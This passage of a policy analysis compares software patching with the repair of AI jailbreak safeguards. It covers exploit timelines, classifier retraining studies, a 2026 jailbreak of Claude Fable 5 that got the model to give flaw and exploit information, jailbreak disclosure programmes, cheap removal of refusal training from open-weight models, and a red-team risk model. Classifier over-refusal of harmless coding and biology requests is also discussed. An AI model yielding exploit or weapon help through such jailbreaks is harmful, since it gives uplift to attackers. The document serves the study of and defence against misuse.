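These are laboratory results from a company that sells the model. The Firefox test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and building an exploit is only one step in an attack. Mythos Preview also failed on more than half the patches, and Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards turned off. But the speed is hard to dismiss, because attacks outside the laboratory have been nearly as quick. The security company ELLIO saw a WordPress fix in 2026 lead to mass exploitation in under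 two days. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, describes an operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software on the last day of August, four days after its flaws were disclosed. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours, and the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

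Attackers may not need the patch to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public fix, starting from a rough idea of what it concerned. Companies therefore gain less than they used to by staying silent until the patch is ready.

Most users install patches slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop reports a median of 43 days from Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, up from 32 a year earlier. In 2025 those organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The two medians come from different data, so the difference between them does not mean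 that either is wrong.

For a rough estimate based on Verizon's figure, suppose 1,000 organisations run a flawed program and the number still unpatched halves every 43 days. An organisation-day is one organisation exposed for one day to attackers who have a working exploit.

| Exploit ready on | Organisations still unpatched | Organisation-days of exposure from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Day 59, as with WannaCry | 386 | about 24,000 |
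| Day 14 | 798 | about 50,000 |
| Day 1 | 984 | about 61,000 |
| The day of the patch | 1,000 | about 62,000 |

Cutting the attacker's time from 59 days to one day multiplies the exposure by about two and a half. Cutting it from one day to none adds less than 2 per cent, so a still faster attacker gains almost nothing. Faster installation would help a great deal. With a half-life of one week, the third row would fall from 61,000 to about 9,000. The calculation probably underestimates exposure at the slowest organisations, many of which never install the patch.

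### How fast attackers move, and what AI has changed

Several companies publish a figure for the time from disclosure to exploitation, and the figures differ widely. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the release of the patch. Its latest average, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), is negative because attackers often use a flaw before the patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, measures from the day a flaw enters the public catalogue. Its figures appear in *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) and, for the first half of 2026, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The security company Rapid7 measures the time until a flaw joins the US government's list of exploited flaws, and reports it in its *Threat Landscape Report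 Infographic*. The Zero Day Clock, a website that collects public reports of exploitation, shows the most alarming trend, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | about −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck, median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
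| VulnCheck, share exploited by the day of publication | 23.6% (2024), 29% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7, median time to the US government's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Zero Day Clock, average time to exploitation | nearly a year (2021) | about a day (2026) |

The Zero Day Clock's trend is the least trustworthy, because the site counts only flaws that attackers are already known to have used. Suppose attackers always exploit half of these flaws within ten days of publication and the other half after 300 days. The site can so far count only the quick half of the flaws published last month. Its chart will therefore show the average falling from over 150 days for older flaws to under ten for recent ones, even though attackers haven't sped up. Real attackers may well be speeding up, but this method exaggerates how much. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026),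 which put the Clock's average at under 20 hours that April, also warned that the data might be less relevant than it looked.

VulnCheck avoids this mistake by grouping flaws of any age by when attackers first used them. The fall in its figure from 120 days to 80 is therefore better evidence that attackers are working faster, though not perfect. Companies and researchers published 45 per cent more flaws in early 2026 than in the previous six months, and when more new flaws are available, attackers will use more of them even if they work no faster.

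A few flaws that spies used in secret for months can pull the average to a week before the patch, even if most attacks still come after it. VulnCheck's figures suggest that this is the case, since attackers had exploited fewer than a quarter of the flaws in its data by the day of publication.

AI's contribution to the speed is disputed. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the previous two years. Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI is credited with discovering, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that people have overhyped the danger relative to the evidence. Kutscher likewise says 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

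The figure of 14 in 1,061, however, shows only that flaws found with AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws. It is little evidence about attackers who use AI to study patches, which is what Xiao and colleagues tested. Garrity's data also stop in June, before the attack on print-management software, and he warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw is public. Most likely, AI had made exploits much cheaper by mid-2026 and criminals had only begun to take advantage. The latest directive from the US government's cybersecurity agency already advises patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days.

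### Whether fixing flaws uses up the supply

All this effort makes sense if each repair leaves attackers with one flaw fewer to find. Rescorla doubted that it did. He imagined a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw and must choose between reporting it and keeping quiet. Reporting leads to a patch, and the patch leads to attacks on people who have not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else finds the flaw. If a criminal does, there will be a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, followed by the public ones. With p as the chance that a criminal finds it, reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

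p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw is worthwhile only when p, the chance that others will rediscover it, exceeds two thirds. If they would do the same damage, p has to exceed one half. For flaws that others seldom rediscover, the researcher would do better not to disclose them.

To estimate p, Rescorla needed to know whether flaws were running out. He used a US government database of flaws from May 2003 to study four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If each product had a limited stock of flaws, people should have found fewer as the years passed. He saw no statistically significant decline in any of the four, and the Windows NT data were so irregular that the curve-fitting program could not fit a curve to them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which a company had introduced them, only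 those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

Rescorla claimed only that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and the data were poor. FreeBSD, another of the four systems, had only 39 flaws in total, so a slow decline would have been easy to miss, and the database often listed the wrong versions or none. He chose assumptions that favoured reporting so that errors in them should not explain his doubts about it. But critics attacked his assumption that people find flaws in random order. In a mailing-list exchange, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004), a programmer said long experience had taught him that others tended to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. If the programmer was right, rediscovery was more likely than Rescorla's model implied, and reporting was worth more.

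In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for the decline in reported flaws in better data. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers care unusually much about security, because they could read every change to its code. For 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, they worked out by hand when each had entered the code and when it was repaired. Of these, 87 were already present in the version they started with. People reported 39 of those original flaws in the first five release periods, about two and a half years, then 33 in the next five and 15 in the last five. They found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but a slow one, since the original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

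Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Nobody records how many hours go into searching for flaws, and Ozment and Schechter say they could not correct for this. They also studied a team that took special care, so their result shows that a supply of flaws can run down, not that it usually does. The other 53 flaws arrived with code added after the study began. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both products became more secure with age, although newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code. Judging by these two products, Rescorla was too pessimistic about depletion.

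His other worry, that attackers may never find the flaws that defenders repair, has held up better. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and their exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, 40 per cent were still unknown to the public, and building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after the flaw was found. Other people independently discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws a year, a measure Ablon calls the collision rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a set of slides on the study. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter survived less than 18 months and a quarter a decade or more, and that severe flaws did not disappear any sooner than minor ones.

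At 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of a collision within ten years is about 44 per cent. By Rescorla's inequality, reporting such a flaw is then worthwhile over ten years only if secret attacks would do at least 1.25 times as much damage as public ones. That might be true of a flaw held by a hostile intelligence service, but it probably isn't true of most flaws.

RAND's figure is not quite the p that Rescorla wanted, though. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, while the greater worry is that a hostile agency finds one and keeps it secret. The collection of flaws was also small and may not have been typical.

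AI may have made the 2017 collision rate out of date. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security analyst who reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Staff who handled the reports had noticed that once one person found a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports followed within days. In another case, a researcher and the companies that distribute Linux agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. These are anecdotes, and a flaw that an AI tool finds easily is the kind that many people will find. But if rediscovery is becoming common, repairs do more good, because more of them fix a flaw that a criminal was about to find.

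### What carries over to AI safeguards

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can repair a safeguard for everyone at once, without anyone installing anything, provided it updates every version it still offers. In the calculation above, all 1,000 organisations would be safe on the day of the repair, and the 61,000 organisation-days would fall to 1,000 for each day the developer took. Exposure then lasts as long as the developer takes to notice the jailbreak, devise a repair and switch it on. Noticing may take longest. A publicly posted jailbreak is easy to notice, but one that a few people keep to themselves resembles the flaws in RAND's collection and could still work when the model is retired.

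Repairing a hosted model also gives attackers much less to study than releasing a software patch does. They can see only that a prompt has stopped working, because they have no patch file to compare with the old version. Even if they worked out what had changed, they would have no unrepaired copies of that model to attack. However, other companies' models may share the weakness, so publishing a detailed account of a repair could still put their users at risk. Open-weight models have neither advantage, and attackers can examine a downloaded copy for as long as they like.

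Software flaws can be repaired more thoroughly than jailbreaks. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular place, and a correct patch removes it and stops every exploit written for it. A jailbreak usually works through something the model is meant to do, such as following instructions or playing a part, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Blocking one prompt is more like blocking one exploit while leaving the flaw in place. OpenAI's repair of November 2023, which left a few less popular jailbreaks working, seems to have been of this kind. An AI developer that suppressed the ability a jailbreak relies on would make its product worse, whereas a software company can usually fix a flaw without removing anything its customers want.

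It is also harder to tell whether a repair to an AI safeguard has worked. Xiao and colleagues could run each exploit against the old and new versions of Firefox and check that it succeeded only on the old one. A jailbreak may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, or fail as written but succeed when reworded.

The hardest part of the comparison with software is whether repairs to AI safeguards use up the supply of jailbreaks. OpenBSD improved partly because much of its code stayed the same, which let repairs accumulate. After seven and a half years, at least 61 per cent of the code was unchanged since the first version in the study. AI developers replace their models far more often, and a new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Developers can still carry lessons over by training a new classifier on the jailbreaks that beat the old one. A developer that blocks combinations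 of known techniques one at a time will never finish, but a repair that stops a whole technique could remove millions of such combinations.

Developers could roughly estimate the supply of jailbreaks by counting how often separate teams find the same ones. If two teams working independently find 20 jailbreaks each and 5 are the same, then each team found a quarter of the other's jailbreaks, and so probably about a quarter of all those within reach. The total would then be near 80, of which the two teams have found 35. If none of their jailbreaks matched, the total would be much larger, and repairing the 40 they found would barely reduce it. The method underestimates the total when both teams start from the same public list of techniques, as most red teams do.

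## How developers repair a defeated AI safeguard

Developers usually repair an AI safeguard by training a classifier to recognise a jailbreak that it missed, along with reworded versions of it, without blocking too many honest users.

### From report to release

A repair starts when the developer learns of the jailbreak from an outside researcher, a bounty claim, a public post or its own monitoring. Monitoring can uncover a jailbreak days after someone used it, but only if the developer still has the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

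Staff then reproduce the jailbreak and judge its severity, mainly by how much it adds to what attackers could already do and how easily others could use it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

One reported jailbreak is too little to train a classifier on. The developer can have another AI model write hundreds of variations on it, each making a different harmful request, and mix them with harmless requests so that the classifier learns the difference. The developer also chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering the threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests.

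Before releasing a new classifier, the developer needs to test it on jailbreaks that were not in its training data, jailbreaks that the previous version caught, and ordinary requests. For a hosted model, switching on the classifier is quick compared with the other steps.

### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can repair a safeguard using very few examples of attacks. They used six kinds of attack against three models of the time, showed each of five defences one or more successful examples of each kind, and had a language model write 1,000 variations per kind. The best defence retrained a classifier that checks incoming requests. After one example of each kind, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6 per cent, and that of altered versions it had never seen by 93.6 per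 cent.

Most of the gain came from the variations. Without them, the retrained classifier still let through about 12 per cent of original and altered attacks combined. With all 1,000 variations, it let through about 1.3 per cent. This helps developers because generating text is easier than waiting for more real attacks.

In other ways, too, the study probably overstates how well the defence works. Refusals of harmless questions barely rose, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they trained the classifier on harmless questions from the same collection they used to test it. They also assumed that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, even if it can't do so in time to block it. A jailbreak that also gets past the later review would never prompt a repair.

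The largest gap is that the study did not test attackers who adapt. Peng and colleagues wrote the altered attacks in advance, and nobody probed the retrained classifier, noticed what failed and tried something else. About one in 16 of the altered attacks that had worked before retraining still worked afterwards. If each had that chance of success, someone who tried 16 would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans help by making later attempts harder than the first. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a developer responds may design attacks around the method, and they leave that possibility to later research.

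Repairing a safeguard after the first few successful attacks works for misuse that needs long, repeated use of the model, such as running a fraud, because most of the harm has not happened yet. It works badly if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

The 2025 study *JailbreaksOverTime* tested jailbreak detectors on ten months of real conversations. A detector trained once got worse as new jailbreaks appeared. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labelling, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. But the people in those conversations had never encountered this detector and were not trying to beat it, so the study leaves the same gap as *Rapid Response*.

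### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a current model, Anthropic's Fable 5, began with a political crisis. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the case for selling Fable 5 to the public rested on its safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic said that none had found a universal jailbreak.

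Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models.

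On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Someone close to the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security concern. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

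Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited only his legal powers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies these as interim controls on technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

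David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public explanation the next day, writing on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In the post, which the blog entry *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) reproduces, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small", and had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the fault.

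Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Hoefer wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that almost everything then known about the order was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in how others understood it.

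Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, the same standard would essentially halt every new release by every leading developer.

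Whether that is true depends on what the standard was. If a developer had to show that no jailbreak of its model existed, Anthropic was right, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan report that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. But Sacks described a milder rule, under which a developer must fix each reported jailbreak or withdraw the model until it has. Companies could operate under that rule, but with many interruptions, because people report new jailbreaks all the time.

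Anthropic's best point is that even the milder rule takes no account of how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers could do without it. If a much smaller model can produce the same answer, stopping Fable 5 from giving it prevents almost no harm. But on 12 June, officials could not easily have known what else the technique would work on. The classifier it had bypassed also guarded the hacking skills that Anthropic itself called dangerous, and the company did not publish its detailed comparison with other models until the end of the month.

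### A repaired classifier and its side effects

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

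By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and called both extraordinarily strong. The 99 per cent figure covers the technique that Amazon reported, so it is more comparable to the 99.6 per cent in *Rapid Response* than to the 93.6 per cent for altered attacks. Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions of the technique or for attackers trying to defeat the new classifier.

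According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls was based on the repair and on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet those commitments.

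The public could have used the bypass for at most three and a half days, from the launch until the evening of 12 June. Switching off the model ended the exposure, and the repair allowed Anthropic to switch it back on. The 19 days before the model returned included a good deal of negotiation, so they are a poor estimate of how long it takes to retrain a classifier.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a problem Fable 5 users had already complained about. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, so the customer loses quality but may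 still get an answer. Anthropic did not say how many more requests the repair affected.

FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 in July is the best independent sign that the safeguards held up after the model's return. But the test used fixed attacks, so it is reassuring mainly about people who copy and combine known techniques.

In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard, a filter that blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported in launch week that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions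 then triggered a switch about 85 per cent less often.

Upkeep can therefore reduce false alarms as well as increase them, at least when the first version was very broad. It is harder to say whether the new classifier also misses more harmful requests, because Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still generally catch them but gives no number.

### The running costs

Developers publish very little about what this work costs. Anthropic has disclosed the main costs for Fable 5, but not the amounts. It pays for a larger safeguards team and a new team that monitors the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It has also promised the US government staff time and a large amount of computing power for testing. The classifiers themselves need much less computing power with the system Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026, according to Understanding AI.

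Bounties probably cost little by comparison. Even Anthropic's $25,000 reward is less than many companies pay an engineer for three months, and Anthropic pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 submitted through its reporting channel.

The largest drawback of a repair may be that it blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 10 million requests a day and 50 of them use a particular jailbreak. A repair stops all 50 but raises the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, which adds about 20,000 refusals a day, or 400 for each misuse prevented. If each refusal loses the developer 10p of business on average, preventing one misuse costs £40. That is a low price if the blocked answers would have helped a serious criminal, but a waste if the criminal could have got them from another model.

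Once attackers give up on the jailbreak, the repair prevents little misuse but still refuses 20,000 harmless requests a day. The developer can't simply remove it, because the jailbreak would start working again. Twenty such repairs would block an extra 4 per cent of harmless requests unless the developer periodically retrained the classifier to be more precise, as Anthropic did for biology. An Anthropic spokesperson warned in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

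Developers could make it harder for attackers to learn from a safeguard by not telling users when it has stepped in. Anthropic tried this at launch, quietly giving worse answers to requests that seemed to be about building rival AI models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the results of their own tests, and within about a day the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. Even when visible, strict safeguards make it harder for outsiders to check what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker model.

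A forced withdrawal is the most disruptive kind of upkeep, because every customer loses the product at once. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn.

### Jailbreaks that nobody can report

Developers can't repair a safeguard if they don't know it has been defeated, and many people who find jailbreaks have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

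Google says such problems need long-term work and that users can report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons and found no way to describe an attack method. They got no acknowledgement or promise of a response. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

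Developers that accept reports of jailbreaks often attach conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic require people who submit jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to be accepted into a programme and to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company agrees to publication. Neither agreement makes clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. A jailbreak that works on several models may therefore be fixed in only one of them.

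The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this tempts companies to play down serious findings, because each one embarrasses a firm that advertises its safeguards. They also suggest that a firm might prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, because a written record of a known weakness could help someone who later sues for negligence. The reasoning is plausible, but they offer no case in which a developer ignored a jailbreak for that reason.

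Fable 5 has a better arrangement for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the June order, since Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Ben Murphy, a policy researcher quoted by Nolan, warned that the same episode might make AI companies less open with the government, now that they have seen what one report led to.

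Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and limit confidentiality to the dangerous details. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would collect reports, warn every affected developer at once, and publish how long each repair took. Neither is neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and the current system has frustrated Barton-Cooper. But published repair times would be useful no matter who collected them. A developer that claims to close jailbreaks within a week is asking for a lot of credit, and outsiders currently can't check the claim.

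### Why nobody can repair an open-weight model

A repair to a hosted model works because the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish an improved version, but the old copies will still work.

Developers of open-weight models, like software companies, rely on other people to install their repairs. Software customers want the protection a patch gives them, but a repair to an open-weight model has to be installed by the person it is meant to stop. A fraudster will keep the old version, though honest users may well upgrade.

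A developer can publish a safety classifier with an open-weight model, and a company that offers the model to its customers can run the classifier too. This protects the company's service but not private copies, whose owners can leave the classifier out. Refusal training comes with the model, but AISI found that anyone can remove it cheaply. One successful removal is enough, because whoever does it can post the altered model for others to download.

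An assessor should therefore give the safeguards on an open-weight model very little credit for lasting protection. They may deter casual misuse by people who wouldn't look for an altered copy, but they stop more determined people only until someone removes them. The important decisions come before release, when the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or withhold the weights.

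Open-weight models also reduce the value of safeguards on hosted ones. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report, is open. A classifier that stops Fable 5 from giving that answer delays an attacker only until they download Kimi. As open-weight models improve, safeguards on hosted models will prevent less uplift, even if nobody ever gets past them.

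## Converting the effort of defeating a safeguard into risk

A red team can report that a safeguard took seven hours to defeat, but a developer cannot tell from that figure how much harm to expect. Seven hours of work would put off someone who is merely curious but would hardly delay someone who has set aside six months to build a weapon.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert the effort of defeating a safeguard into risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an imaginary developer that has to keep the expected harm from its AI assistant below a set threshold. The only attackers it covers are novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying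 to cause large-scale harm. In its model, a safeguard reduces risk by using up the novice's time.

### The evasion curve

The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests covering the path from idea to harm. Red team members then try to get them answered, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they have got answered after a given amount of work. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

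Enforcing account bans during the test would distort the results, because testers would spend their time opening new accounts. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds to their measured effort the time a separate team needed to get a replacement account.

The test also has to be adjusted for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon. During the test, the developer patches every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first, because it assumes a novice has no use for more than three answers a day.

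### From the curve to expected harm

The evasion curve is one of several inputs to the risk estimate. Threat specialists estimate most of the others, partly from tests of what the model can do without its safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year |
| D | Average damage from a successful attempt |
| T | Time an attacker will invest in an attempt |
| f_T(t) | How common each length of time t is among attackers |
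| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant |
| r | Number of harmful requests the attacker has completed |
| Q | Requests completed per unit of time when nothing blocks them |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to complete r requests |

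The expected harm a year, R, has the same form whether or not an assistant is available:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is an average. It takes the chance of success at each length of time and weights it by the share of attackers who persist that long. Using p_none gives R_none, the harm that would happen anyway, while p_pre and p_post give R_pre and R_post. The uplift that remains with safeguards in place is

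U = R_post − R_none

The paper's printed equation for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a mistake. Clymer and colleagues define p_none and describe the first step as estimating risk with no assistant, yet p_none appears in none of their equations. As printed, U would be the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with the unsafeguarded one. Since safeguards only slow attackers down, U could never be above zero, and every model would pass, however dangerous.

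The misprint gives R_pre − R_post, which is the harm that the safeguards prevent. A cost-benefit calculation needs that number, but Clymer and colleagues need the risk that remains, because they are comparing it with a threshold.

The last equation links the red team's results to the attacker's chances:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and can use ten a week has six weeks of work to do. If getting past the safeguards takes another four weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success in week ten that they would otherwise have had in week six. Some attackers will have given up by then, and the safeguard will have prevented the harm they would have caused.

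### What a week of evasion is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Novices make ten attempts a year, and each success causes £10 million of damage. Each week of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success with an unrestricted AI assistant and 0.2 points without one. Half the attackers give up after 4 weeks, 30 per cent after 12 and 20 per cent after 30. To get any help from the assistant, an attacker must first find a universal jailbreak, which then keeps working. Without an assistant, the expected harm is £2.3 million a year.

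| Time needed to find a jailbreak | Expected harm a year | Uplift remaining | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £11.6m | £9.3m | 0% |
| 1 week | £10.6m | £8.3m | 11% |
| 4 weeks | £8.0m | £5.7m | 39% |
| 12 weeks | £4.7m | £2.4m | 74% |
| 24 weeks | £2.3m | £0 | 100% |

The rows differ only in evasion time. Each of the first three weeks of evasion time prevents £1 million of harm, because every attacker loses a week of useful work. From about the tenth week, each extra week prevents £200,000, because only the most patient fifth of attackers are still trying to use the assistant.

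The table differs from the equation in one way, which is that attackers use whichever route gives them the better chance. An assessor should assume this too. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. With 24 weeks of evasion, that would put the harm at £1.2 million, less than if the assistant did not exist, because attackers would waste months on it.

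AISI's expert needed seven hours to defeat the safeguards on the better-defended model, less than a fifth of a working week. If an attacker loses those hours only once, the safeguards remove about 2 per cent of the uplift. But if patches make the attacker search again every day, each eight hours of progress takes fifteen hours, and the safeguards remove 58 per cent. A developer can therefore gain more by making attackers repeat their work than by lengthening the first search a little, provided that its patches force them to start over.

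The average evasion time can also mislead. Suppose half the attackers know a working jailbreak from the first day and the other half need 24 weeks to find one. The average is 12 weeks, but the expected harm is £7.0 million, compared with £4.7 million if every attacker needed 12 weeks. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a range of possible times. A developer that used only the red team's average would underestimate the harm, especially after someone had shared a jailbreak with some of the attackers.

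### When a jailbreak appears overnight

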